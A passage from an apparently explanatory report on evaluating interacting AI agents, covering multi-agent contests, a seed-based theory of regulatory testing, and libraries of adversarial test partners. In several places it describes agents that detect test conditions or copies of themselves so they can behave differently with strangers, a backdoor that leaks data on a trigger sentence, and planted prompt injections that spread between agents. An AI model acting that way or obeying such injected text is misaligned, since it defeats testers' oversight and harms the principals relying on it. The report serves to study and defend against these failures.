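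The agents acted in text simulations of five situations:

- **Haggling:** fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- **Pub coordination:** friends with different favourite pubs try to meet in the same one, which may turn out to be closed.
- **Labor collective action:** workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay or earn their wages.
- **Reality show:** contestants talk and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.
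- **State formation:** two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios, with different settings, co-players and numbers of players. They had designed most co-players to follow familiar human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional cooperation. They also included a few populations that offered no real opportunity to cooperate, to check whether the agents would notice.

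The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario but much lower in most others. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent. Most of the others did about as well as the baseline or significantly worse.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These effects are hard to separate with so few scenarios. For example, four of the five situations have the persuasion label, so its effect partly reflects the difference between haggling and the other four.

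The most important finding for a developer is that many agents seem to have done better in development than in the final evaluation. Multiple participants reported markedly higher scores on the public scenarios, and Smith and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason. They did not measure the gap, and teams also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model during the contest, which could explain part of the gap. Still, months of daily feedback give a team many chances to fit its agent to the public scenarios, so a good score there is weak evidence of how the agent will perform with unfamiliar partners.

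The final round raised a related doubt, that the organisers' co-players may have been poor substitutes for agents built by other teams. The main ranking used Elo, the rating system from chess, and the organisers checked it with several voting rules that treat results as ballots. In the first round, an entry called in2ai_megamind came first or second under every method. In the final round, the top five entries and the baseline played with one another, and in2ai_megamind came last on Elo, below the baseline, though it was fourth of six under the voting rules. The winner of the final round had been fourth on Elo in the first round and thirteenth under one experimental method. Elo is noisy when agents are close in strength, so the reversal is only suggestive.

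Two entries tried to detect copies of themselves. One, Sherlock, changed its strategy depending on whether it appeared to be in a resident or a visitor test. Both finished below the baseline on Elo, but a more capable agent could use such detection to behave well among its copies and differently with everyone else. A tester can look for this by varying the number of copies and disguising some of them.

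### Tournaments in 2025 and 2026

Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best current models. It sometimes produced no relevant output in the contest. The average of 0.426 is therefore weak evidence about the agents companies deploy now. Newer tournaments use stronger models but follow the held-out protocol less closely.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes the nearest successor, a NeurIPS 2025 contest in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. The agents played a troop-allocation game, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a word-clue game, and Secret Mafia, in which some players hide their roles. Teams could choose their own models, though one of the two divisions allowed only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. After three months of open play, the qualifying teams froze their agents for a final stage. The partners were only partly unseen, because teams had been able to play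 against earlier versions of their rivals' agents.

Overfitting occurred here too. The team RLGaming reported that its trained agents had become fitted to particular troop allocations and had learned to always defect in the dilemma. In the final stage, its small-model entry won 48% of its troop-allocation games but only 1.9% of its 257 dilemma games. The organisers concluded that many of the trained agents had learned to exploit their training opponents rather than to play well against varied ones.

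The contest also showed that error-prone partners can distort a test's results. In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked small-model agent made an error in 4 of 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129, and an opponent forfeited in 61. The organisers propose that a ranking mostly measures how well agents survive other agents' mistakes if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games that break off typically do so before half their expected length. Similarly, a purchasing agent could look safe because most of the test sellers crashed before they asked for a deposit.

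Several research teams have run tournaments among models from different companies:

- *SocialGym* (2026) has models play 22 games against agents that run on other models, and never against themselves, because a model's score depends on whom it plays.
- *SidConArena* (2026) runs a trading game both with copies of one model and with mixed models.
- *Cattle Trade* (2026) tests bidding and bargaining among models from four companies, and also against three fixed programs.
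- *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) compares 12 language-model participants over 480 three-player matches in ten board games.

In each of these, one research team set up all the agents, so the partners differ mainly in their models. In Concordia, separate teams set up the agents, but all of them used the same model. Sellers in an open market will differ in both respects. All of these tournaments also rank agents by points or wins, and a high rank does not show that an agent is safe.

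### Simulating a distribution of partners

A vendor can't realistically organise a contest before every release. Reid and colleagues prefer joint testing by organisations whose agents will interact. If these organisations have no shared testing environment, or if nobody knows who the partners will be, the fallback is to test against a simulated distribution of plausible partners, which could include other instances of the deployer's own agent.

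To test the purchasing agent, developers might combine five models, two harnesses, four sets of instructions and three aims to make 120 different sellers. One group could build the sellers and hide 40 of them from the group that improves the purchasing agent. Testing the agent against those 40 would at least show whether it has overfitted to the other 80.

The main weakness is that all 120 sellers come from options the developers thought of. If every simulated seller bargains on its own, the test will not cover one that hands part of the negotiation to a freight company's agent. Reid and colleagues consider simulation less realistic than joint testing because it depends strongly on assumptions about how other organisations build and configure their agents. Hidden partners from the developers' own generator can still be a hard test. In Villin and colleagues' cooking game, they caused the minimum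 score to fall sharply, but that result does not show how much further it would fall with partners somebody else had designed.

Copies of the agent are the easiest partners to obtain and the right ones for a resident test, but they are too similar to the agent to be good substitutes for strangers. Two copies will usually interpret "deadline" in the same way and miss the same errors in a quotation, so testing them together is unlikely to reveal the ambiguity or the missed errors.

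A simulated distribution also goes out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents using new strategies compete for the same slots. Deploying agents helps cause such changes, so even an accurate distribution needs regular revision.

These weaknesses affect estimates of how often a failure happens more than evidence that it can happen. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's *capability* to do something from its *propensity* to do it under deployment conditions, and observe that testers have to rely more on capability as those conditions become less certain. Suppose two of the 120 simulated sellers get the purchasing agent to reveal its reserve price. The developers now know that this can happen, however common such sellers are. The 1.7% rate is much less informative because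 it depends on the mix of sellers they chose.

### Measuring harm to others as well as success

The held-out protocol can serve as a safety test, but the tester has to change what it measures. Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the focal players alone. If m of the N players are focal and player i receives reward Rᵢ, then

focal score = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the focal players.

A later Melting Pot contest used the same measure. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), the organisers rescaled it so that a score above 1 meant the focal agents had beaten the best baseline. The focal agents could have reached such a score in ways that left the other players worse off.

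In the joint order, suppose the purchasing agent is a visitor among seven strangers. Five of them have committed and two have declined, so the purchasing agent's commitment is the sixth. If it keeps that commitment, each of the six saves €1,000. If it withdraws at the last minute to accept a private offer of €1.75 per bracket, it saves €1,250, which raises its score by €250, but the five strangers lose discounts worth €5,000 in total.

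Leibo and colleagues propose a secondary measure that captures this loss:

background score = (1/(N − m)) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the background players.

In the example, it falls from about €714 to zero. A low background score could also mean that the scenario is hard for everyone, so the tester should run the same scenario with a reference agent in the focal agent's place and compare the results. Leibo and colleagues also measure how evenly rewards are distributed among the background players, which can move in a different direction from their average reward. In a game based on Chicken, where the worst outcome occurs if both players refuse to yield, prosocial agents greatly increased the others' average reward but made the distribution slightly less equal.

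Measures of cooperation also have a problem: agents can cooperate against somebody who is not in the test. Two sellers who both keep their price at €1.95 are cooperating successfully, but the buyer pays more as a result. In Concordia's labour scenario, a high score means the workers stood together against their boss. A purchasing agent that quickly reveals its reserve price may also reach more agreements, but its principal would consider this a failure.

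A safety version would therefore record failures as well as rewards. The tester writes down in advance which joint histories are permitted and checks the full record of every run. For a unilateral property such as the spending cap, any violation counts against the focal agent, whoever the partner was. For a conditional guarantee, the tester first checks whether the partner met the assumption. If it did not, the run tests only how the agent responds to a broken assumption. For a joint property such as freedom from deadlock, every failure counts, but the tester must also work out which agents contributed to it. *MINDGAMES* is a useful model for this because it counts an agent's own errors and forfeits separately from those of its opponents.

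A safety test also needs many partners that gain by cheating, whereas Concordia mostly contains situations in which cooperation is beneficial. It needs more than Concordia's 14 scenarios, too. Even if those 14 had been a random sample and an agent had passed them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across scenarios would be about 19%.

Finally, the tester has to keep the partners hidden. If a vendor sees which sellers defeated its agent, repairs the agent and repeats the test with the same sellers, those sellers have become development partners, and the tester has to confirm the second result with new ones. Publishing the partners has the same effect on a larger scale. The organisers of the 2025 contest released a fixed set of strong entries so anyone can test a new agent in 198 games and compare results with others, but developers can now also train against those entries.

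## When passing against reference agents guarantees safety with one another

Published test partners can still be useful, because they can coordinate developers who never see one another's agents. Li and colleagues developed a theory in which a regulator publishes a *seed*, a set of reference agents that every developer tests against separately. The aim is that any agents that pass will also be safe with one another, even though nobody has run them together. UN Regulation 157 already sets car makers a similar test, in which another car cuts in front of an automated lane-keeping system in a range of scripted manoeuvres. Li and colleagues show that requiring an agent to be safe with every seed agent, the obvious pass mark, is too weak to ensure that passing agents are safe with one another.

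### Points in the plane

In the simplest example, each agent is a point in the plane, and a group is safe if no two points are more than a fixed distance apart, say 10 m. The seed is a single point. One developer places a point 9 m east of it and another places a point 9 m west. Both points are safe with the seed, but they are 18 m apart, so they are unsafe with each other.

A stricter check requires a point to be safe with every safe group that contains the seed. Only the seed passes, because for any other point, one of those groups could include a point 10 m from the seed on the opposite side, and the two would be too far apart.

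Suppose the regulator adds a second seed point, 8 m east of the first. Fewer points pass the simple check, because they must lie within 10 m of both seeds. The western point is 17 m from the new seed, so it fails. But more points pass the strict check, including every point on the line between the seeds, because anything within 10 m of both seeds is also within 10 m of every point between them.

When the three seed points are the corners of a triangle with 10 m sides, the two checks give the same result. Any two points within 10 m of all three corners are also within 10 m of each other, so developers can rely on the simple check.

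### Arenas, compatible sets and conventions

To cover agents that act, Li and colleagues define an *arena* with four parts: the set of all agents that might take part, the set of outcomes a tester can record, an outcome generator, and the set of unacceptable outcomes. The outcome generator takes an *arrangement*, which is a finite ordered list of agents that may include the same agent more than once, and returns the outcomes that can occur when those agents run together. For the purchasing agent, the outcome generator could be a simulated market, with late delivery as an unacceptable outcome.

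A set of agents is *compatible* if no arrangement of its members can produce an unacceptable outcome. Arrangements include copies of one agent and groups of three or more. Such groups can fail even when every pair is safe. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) found similar failures inside single agents. Updates to three components of an agent were safe alone and in every pair, but all three together caused a safety violation. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that a model recording only pairwise links misses a danger that arises when two capabilities together unlock a third.

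A small example illustrates the remaining definitions. Suppose only three designs of trading agent exist. Arrival agents take "deadline" to mean the arrival date, Dispatch agents take it to mean the dispatch date, and Explicit agents always state both dates and ask for clarification if a partner gives only one. An Explicit agent works with all three designs, but an Arrival agent and a Dispatch agent misunderstand each other. The regulator publishes one Explicit agent as the seed.

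- A **seed** can be any compatible set of agents.
- A **seed-compatible agent** is one that the regulator could add to the seed without making it incompatible. All three designs qualify.
- A **maximal compatible set** contains the seed and is compatible, but would stop being compatible if anybody added another agent. Here there are two such sets, Explicit with Arrival and Explicit with Dispatch.
- The **closure** of the seed consists of the agents that belong to every maximal compatible set. Here it contains only Explicit.
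- A **future-proof agent** is one that anybody can add to any compatible set containing the seed without making that set incompatible. Only Explicit qualifies.

Each maximal compatible set can be seen as the agents that follow one convention. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work, but cars that follow different conventions are not compatible. A future-proof agent has not committed to any convention that the seed leaves open.

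### Three results and why they hold

The proofs use two facts. First, any subset of a compatible set is compatible, because every arrangement of the subset is also an arrangement of the full set. Second, any compatible set can grow into a maximal one by adding agents for as long as the set stays compatible. If there are infinitely many agents, this second fact requires Zorn's lemma from set theory, which applies because each arrangement contains only finitely many agents.

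Write F₀ for the seed. The seed-compatible agents are the union of the maximal compatible sets:

S(F₀) = ⋃ F, over all maximal compatible sets F containing F₀.

An agent is seed-compatible exactly when it belongs to a maximal compatible set containing the seed, because every compatible set can be extended to a maximal one and every subset of a compatible set is compatible. So all seed-compatible agents are safe together only if there is exactly one such maximal set. If there are two, some agents that pass with the seed will fail with one another.

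The future-proof agents are the intersection of the same sets:

FP(F₀) = ⋂ F, over all maximal compatible sets F containing F₀.

An agent is future-proof exactly when it belongs to every maximal set. If it belongs to every maximal set, it is compatible with any compatible group that contains the seed, because that group can be extended to a maximal set, which includes the agent. Conversely, a future-proof agent must be compatible with every maximal set, and a maximal set already contains every agent compatible with it, so the agent must be a member. Since all future-proof agents belong to the same maximal sets, they are safe with one another, and developers get this joint guarantee without exchanging any information.

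Finally, enlarging the seed never removes a future-proof agent, provided the larger seed is compatible. The maximal sets that contain the larger seed are the original maximal sets that include the new seed agents. Since no new sets are added, their intersection cannot shrink and their union cannot grow. If the regulator adds an Arrival agent to the seed, Dispatch agents fail with the seed, while Arrival agents become future-proof.

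A contract such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets its convention as a written rule before anyone deploys an agent. A regulator who uses a seed can leave conventions open at first and settle them later by adding agents. Using a seed may suit a market where many agents are already running.

### A chain of braking cars

Li and colleagues' first case study is a line of cars in one lane, all travelling at speed v₀ with the same gap g₀ between bumpers. The leading car brakes suddenly, and each car behind reacts in turn. A car's design consists of its braking rate b and its reaction delay τ. From the moment the car ahead brakes, a following car needs

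h = v₀τ + v₀²/(2b)

to stop. Suppose the speed is 20 m/s and the gap is 20 m. The seed car brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.25 s, so it needs 5 + 50 = 55 m. Car A brakes at 4.2 m/s² after 1 s and needs 67.6 m. Car B brakes at 5.5 m/s² after 1 s and needs 56.4 m. In the table, the front car starts the braking, so its own delay does not count.

| Front car | Rear car | Front car stops in | Rear car needs | Gap left |
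|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | A | 50.0 m | 67.6 m | 2.4 m |
| A | Seed | 47.6 m | 55.0 m | 12.6 m |
| Seed | B | 50.0 m | 56.4 m | 13.6 m |
| B | Seed | 36.4 m | 55.0 m | 1.4 m |
| A | A | 47.6 m | 67.6 m | 0 m |
| B | B | 36.4 m | 56.4 m | 0 m |
| A | B | 47.6 m | 56.4 m | 11.3 m |
| B | A | 36.4 m | 67.6 m | −11.3 m |

Both cars pass with the seed car and with copies of themselves, although each stops just touching its copy, which the study counts as acceptable. But if A follows B, A needs about 11 m more room than it has. Tests with the seed car missed this problem because the seed car brakes too gently to endanger A and reacts quickly enough to stop safely behind B.

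In this arena, a convention is a limit on how hard a car may brake. If the limit is b m/s², every car must be able to stop within 20 + 200/b metres. The seed car is compatible with any limit between 4 and about 5.7 m/s², so there are infinitely many maximal sets. Car A belongs only to the set with a limit of 4.2, and car B only to the set with a limit of 5.5.

A future-proof car has to fit all these conventions at once. Let B_max be the hardest braking rate in the seed, H the longest stopping distance in the seed, and b_lim the hardest braking of which any car is capable. Li and colleagues show that a car is future-proof exactly when

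b ≤ B_max and h ≤ max{H, g₀ + v₀²/(2b_lim)}.

If no car can brake harder than 8 m/s², the last term is 45 m. A future-proof car must therefore brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop within 55 m. Very few cars other than the seed car meet both conditions.

Suppose the regulator adds a second seed car, which brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second. Future-proof cars may now brake at up to 5 m/s². A car that brakes at 4.8 m/s² after 0.6 s, and so stops in 53.7 m, becomes future-proof. Car A now fails because it would run into the new seed car. Car B still passes with both seed cars, though it is not future-proof.

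If the second seed car instead takes a full second to react, it needs 60 m to stop. The only remaining convention is then to brake at no more than 5 m/s² and stop within 60 m. Every car that is safe with this seed is future-proof, and both A and B fail. The slower reference car makes a better test because it leaves no slack for developers to use in different ways.

### Robots in a warehouse

The second case study has no such formula, so Li and colleagues found the compatible sets by simulation. Robots move through a grid of narrow corridors towards their goals. They plan routes in the same way and differ only in their *yielding zone*. A robot stops if another robot occupies any cell in this zone, which can be any subset of eight nearby cells, giving 2⁸ = 256 designs. Groups of four to six robots ran through 360 set-ups on three maps. A group failed if robots collided or took more than ten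 times as long as the set-up's longest route required.

Only 38 of the 256 designs were compatible with copies of themselves. Of these, 18 yield to the left, 16 to the right and 4 to both sides. A robot that yields to the left and one that yields to the right cannot avoid colliding, so no compatible set contains both kinds. The 38 designs form 96 maximal compatible sets. Most are pairs, and the largest contains five designs. A developer could therefore test a robot thoroughly with copies of itself and still learn very little about whether it will work with a competitor's robot.

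Robot 5, in Li and colleagues' numbering, belongs to six maximal sets. If it is the only seed agent, it is also the only future-proof agent. If the regulator adds robot 2, two maximal sets remain, and only robots 2 and 5 are future-proof. If the regulator adds robot 1 instead, only the maximal set with five members remains, and all five are future-proof. Robot 1 is the better addition because it is compatible with fewer designs, so adding it leaves only one possible convention.

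These counts are less certain than the proofs. The robots make some choices at random, such as how long to yield, so repeating the tests could change how some borderline pairs are classified. Other maps could also reveal failures that did not occur in these 360 set-ups.

### What a developer can learn from the seed alone

So far, deciding which agents are future-proof has required knowing the whole arena, but a developer has only the agent and the seed. In a *seed-only test*, the developer runs arrangements made up of seed agents and copies of the agent under test, and the verdict depends only on the recorded outcomes. Two agents that produce the same outcomes in every such run must therefore get the same verdict.

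A seed-only test is sound if every agent that passes it is future-proof. Its *testing loss* is the set of future-proof agents that it rejects. A test that rejects every agent is sound but has the largest possible loss. Some loss may be unavoidable, because a sound test must reject any future-proof agent that has the same results as an agent that is not future-proof. Li and colleagues call the remaining future-proof agents *separable*, and only these can pass a sound test.

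In the braking example, the developer records the smallest gap between the cars. The developer can work out a car's delay and braking rate from three runs, with the car behind its own copy, behind the seed car and in front of the seed car, so a test without any loss is possible. Two copies of the seed car stop 15 m apart, and a new car passes if the gap is at least 15 m both when it drives in front of the seed car and when it drives behind it. Car A leaves 12.6 m in front and 2.4 m behind, and car B leaves 1.4 m and 13.6 m, so both fail, although both would have passed with the obvious pass mark of zero.

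In the warehouse, the tester records only whether a collision or a timeout occurred. All seed-compatible robots then have identical records, with no collisions and no timeouts. If the seed belongs to more than one maximal set, some of these robots are not future-proof. Because their records are identical, a sound test has to reject them all, even the seed robots.

Li and colleagues suggest two remedies. The tester can record more, such as the robots' full paths. This separates agents that looked alike before and can only increase the number that a sound test can pass. Alternatively, the regulator can choose a seed that belongs to only one maximal set, so that a record without failures is enough.

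The braking example suggests another remedy, making the runs harder than deployment. If the cars start 5 m apart instead of 20 m, a car avoids hitting the seed car if and only if it would have left at least 15 m in the original test. A tester who can see only whether the cars collide could then reach the correct verdict.

### Applying the theory to language-model agents

Li and colleagues mention language-model agents as a motivation but did not test any, so what follows is inference from their theory and from other studies.

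Language-model agents do adopt incompatible conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that her partner Bob can see the animal. The team gains 10 points if Bob guesses correctly, loses 10 if he guesses wrongly, and gains half a point if he declines to guess. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat", which worked when it played with itself. In one game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it switched on the light for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. In its reasoning, each model treated its own interpretation as the usual or natural one.

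Suppose any negative score is unacceptable. An agent that removes the wall as Alice and declines to guess from the light as Bob is then future-proof, provided its partners report the animal correctly when they can see it. If this cautious agent is the seed, an agent with the "cat" convention and an agent with the "dog" convention would each pass with it, then fail with each other. If any score below 5 is unacceptable instead, the cautious agent fails too, because it gets only half a point when its partner uses the light.

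Hayler and colleagues also gave all agents a short text telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions, which is closer to a written contract than to a seed. The text reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2. However, in games where the players could have developed a convention during play, it kept them on the safe option. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 did.

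Models share some conventions. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models and found that, without communicating, they often coordinated at least as well as humans. But they consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or cultural nuance. A regulator therefore could not assume that agents from different vendors would agree on which choice is obvious, and would have to include agents in the seed that settle this.

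The theory allows for chance by letting the outcome generator return every outcome above a certain likelihood. This definition does not suit free text, where any particular transcript is so unlikely that even a disastrous one would fall below the threshold. A tester would instead have to limit the total probability of all unacceptable outcomes. The three results still hold with that change, because their proofs require only that compatibility is a yes-or-no property of each arrangement.

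In practice, testing takes many more runs, because one success is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Scores from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and they still varied at the setting meant to remove randomness. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

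With ten seed agents and groups of up to four, there are 4,994 arrangements that include the focal agent. Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes about 300 runs for each arrangement, or about 1.5 million runs in total. Many of these arrangements will be redundant, but someone would have to show which ones.

In the theory, an updated agent is a new agent and has to pass again. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one that was evaluated for safety. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved to newer models. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check in which Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test of a database function one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a silent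 change in infrastructure, but a single failure could also be due to chance.

The seed has the same problem. If a reference agent runs on a model that its vendor can change, two developers who test a month apart may face different seeds. The regulator would need to run the seed agents on fixed copies of models, with fixed instructions.

**Enormous agent spaces.** Li and colleagues point out that agents can stop being future-proof when new designs appear, because the new designs may form additional maximal sets. If agents can exchange any text, this could leave almost no agents future-proof. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that does nothing dangerous until it receives one particular message. Suppose a seller's agent copies a seed agent's behaviour, except that it leaks the buyer's drawings when it reads a certain sentence.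 If no seed agent ever writes that sentence, the seller's agent is seed-compatible. A purchasing agent that might write the sentence is then not future-proof, even if the sentence is sensible. The same argument applies to every other sentence that no seed agent writes.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that no list of approved agents can be drawn up so that two agents are safe together if and only if both are on the list. This is consistent with the theory of Li and colleagues, because a regulator who approves only future-proof agents excludes some pairs that would have been safe.

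Seed-only tests also cannot distinguish a future-proof purchasing agent from a double that behaves identically with seed agents and with its own copies, but cheats anyone it recognises as a stranger. The two agents' records are the same even if the test records every word, so a sound test has to reject the honest agent as well. Such a double may be technically feasible. A published seed is hard to disguise, and *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that language models can recognise partners from their own model family, and some from other families, and may adapt their behaviour when they know whom they face.

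These are worst cases, and most vendors will not build such agents. A tester could exclude some of them by inspecting the agent's code and instructions, but this goes beyond a seed-only test and requires access that vendors may refuse.

The braking example has a formula for the closure, and the warehouse has only 256 designs to simulate. Language-model agents have neither a formula nor such a small set of designs. Li and colleagues say that computing which agents are separable is intractable in general, and they leave the choice of seed as an open problem. A regulator could collect plausible agents, run them together and look for groups that work. But if the collection missed a design that added another convention, the calculated closure would be too large, and the regulator would have no way of knowing.

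The theory is likely to be most useful where a market's rules keep the agent space small. A bracket marketplace could restrict agents to a few fields, such as price, quantity and arrival date, each with one defined meaning and a limited range of values. Agents could still decide very differently what to enter, but no field could hold a hidden trigger sentence. Telecommunications engineers have a similar reason to avoid optional features. According to ITU's *Pillar 2 Interoperability events*, products that conform to the same protocol may still fail to work together if they support different options, but if there are no options, conformance tests alone give reasonable assurance that they will.

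In a more open market, a developer can still use a seed to reject agents, because a purchasing agent that fails with a seed agent is certainly not future-proof. A pass with a comfortable margin, such as when both sides explicitly agree on a delivery date instead of happening to choose the same one, is better evidence than a bare pass. But it does not provide the guarantee that the braking cars get from their 15 m.

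## Building shared libraries of adversarial test partners

The agents in a seed are safe with one another, so a developer who tests only with them learns little about how the purchasing agent would handle a seller that lies, makes mistakes or follows a hacker's instructions. If each developer built such sellers alone, they would repeat one another's work, and each would miss whatever its own staff had not thought of. With a shared library of test partners, developers could pool these sellers and compare results.

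No complete shared library of adversarial test partners seems to exist yet for agents that trade, though some of the parts do. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a security benchmark for language-model agents, includes attackers, defenders and saved transcripts in a public, versioned package. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) is open software that tests a complete agent, with its tools and guardrails, in 25 turns of adversarial conversation. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, people attack anonymised models and must write every attack by hand, so the competition produces attacks but no partner that can run by itself. The larger environments where many companies would enter their own agents are still proposals or under construction.

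### What a library would hold

A library for the purchasing agent would need at least five kinds of seller.

| Partner | Example | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Quotes honestly and reports delays | The agent refuses a good deal |
| Incompetent | Quotes for 500 brackets instead of 5,000 | The agent accepts the error or waits for ever |
| Greedy | Opens at €2.60 and concedes slowly | The agent overpays or reveals its limit |
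| Deceptive | Delivers three small orders, then keeps the deposit on a large one | The agent relaxes its checks too far |
| Compromised | Forwards instructions that a hacker has planted | The agent obeys them or passes them on |

If the test had no cooperative sellers, an agent that refuses every deal would pass. The deceptive seller builds up trust and defects when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. A test that ends after one order would miss it. The compromised seller represents attacks that already happen. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Some planted instructions tell the agent that reads them to pass them on. The test should therefore include a second agent, such as the manufacturer's finance agent, to show whether the instructions spread.

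The partners need a common interface, or every vendor would have to adapt its agent to each of them. *Adaptive Adversaries* defines each scenario as a plug-in that specifies the role and task of the agent under test, the attacker's goal and permitted inputs, the required output format, and a program that checks whether the attack succeeded. A separate program passes the messages, counts the rounds and records the replies. In a bracket scenario, the attacker's goal might be to obtain a deposit through messages and quotations alone, and the checking program would read the payment log. This is more reliable than asking another model whether the agent was deceived.

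The library would also keep complete logs so that others can check a verdict. But a log cannot replace a live partner, because a recorded seller cannot respond to a counter-offer that the original buyer never made. Each release of the library needs a version number, and each result should be reported with the version the agent passed. *Adaptive Adversaries* includes digital fingerprints of its files so that any later change can be detected.

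Before a release, developers would test their agent with the public part of the library as often as they liked. They would then freeze the agent and give it to the library's operator, who would run it with a hidden set of partners. The operator would report failures separately for each kind of seller, because an average could hide failures with the rarer kinds.

### Hand-written personas

The simplest way to make a new seller is to instruct a language model to play a particular character. Liu and colleagues did this to test whether the buyer they had trained to negotiate could withstand emotional pressure. They rewrote their simulated seller's instructions in three ways. The begging seller pleads desperately for a higher price, the insulting seller uses threats and harsh language, and the unyielding seller praises its own position and refuses nearly every offer.

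The scores use the buyer's training reward, which is 1 for a deal at the seller's cost, 0 for a deal at the full budget or no deal, and −1 for an offer above the budget. The averages were as follows.

| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained buyer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Same model before training | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
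| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' low scores with the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But these models did almost as badly with the neutral seller, so the begging seems to have had little effect. Insults had a much larger effect, cutting GPT-5.4's score by about two-thirds. Buyers could gain little from the unyielding seller, though the trained buyer still scored 0.12. Ranking these buyers by their lowest score would mostly measure how they did with this seller, a problem that regret avoids.

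The personas change the seller's tone and stubbornness but little else. None of the three descriptions includes inventing a delivery date or disappearing with a deposit, and the same model plays all of them, so they may share its blind spots. Hand-written personas generally cover only what their writers imagined, which is more likely to include an insulting seller than one whose quotations quietly redefine "deadline."

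### Automatically generated populations

A language model can also write the descriptions. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to create training partners for reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated games where two players share a reward. The same approach could generate test partners for a library.

PopGen first gives a language model a description of the game and asks for many more kinds of player than it needs, along with an estimate of how likely each one is. In a game where two cooks make soup, one kind of player might only carry onions to the pot. The model then selects the best descriptions, meaning those that are realistic, relevant to the game and specific. To measure how diverse they are, the researchers turn each description k into a vector eₖ of length 1, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Diversity is the average over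 all pairs of

√(2(1 − eₖ · eₗ)),

which is the distance between the two vectors. In sets of 30 descriptions, PopGen's diversity was 0.73, and another model rated their quality at 12.7 out of 15. Requesting each description separately produced better ones, at 14.5, but they were much more alike, with a diversity of 0.45.

In the second stage, the model turns each description into a Python program that plays the game. The program plays from several starting positions, and a model that can interpret images judges whether each run matches the description. The share of runs that match is the program's *adherence*. If adherence is below a target, another model uses the runs to suggest corrections, and the cycle repeats until the program reaches the target or the attempts run out.

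Teiletche and colleagues then trained an agent with these programs as partners, pairing it more often with the ones it struggled with. They tested it with held-out partners that they had specified in advance without using language models. The agent had the highest average score in each of the four games, but in two of them its results overlapped with those of the next-best method. The scores with each agent's worst held-out partner were as follows:

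| Training partners | Meeting at a landmark | Gathering food | Hunting | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| Best of four other methods | 1.40 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 11.2 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |

PopGen's lead was larger than the variation between runs only in the hunting game. In the cooking game, the standard deviation was 44.6, more than the score.

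The researchers also varied how many distinct kinds of partner the agents trained with in the cooking game. Agents that trained with only one or two kinds scored about zero with at least one held-out partner in every run. With three or more kinds, the average worst-case score rose to as much as 39. Diversity stopped growing after about four kinds, probably because there are only a few jobs to do in a kitchen. Free-text bargaining allows many more strategies, so a library of sellers would presumably have to be much larger.

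Whoever maintains a library also needs to know whether its partners behave as labelled. PopGen's average adherence was 0.66, so about a third of the runs did not match the description. The same model wrote and judged the programs, so this figure may be too high. If the purchasing agent has no failures with 40 sellers labelled deceptive, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate with deceptive sellers is about 7% if all 40 tried to deceive it, but about 11% if only 26 did. A library should therefore publish each partner's adherence.

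PopGen would need changes for a market. A seller that writes free text is hard to reduce to a program of fixed rules, so the tester would probably give each description to a language model, making each seller a machine-written persona. Selecting partners for realism suits a shared kitchen but is risky in a safety test. It would probably have excluded the robot that won by lying on the ground and the Go program that beat KataGo with moves no expert would choose.

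### Stored adversaries and real agents

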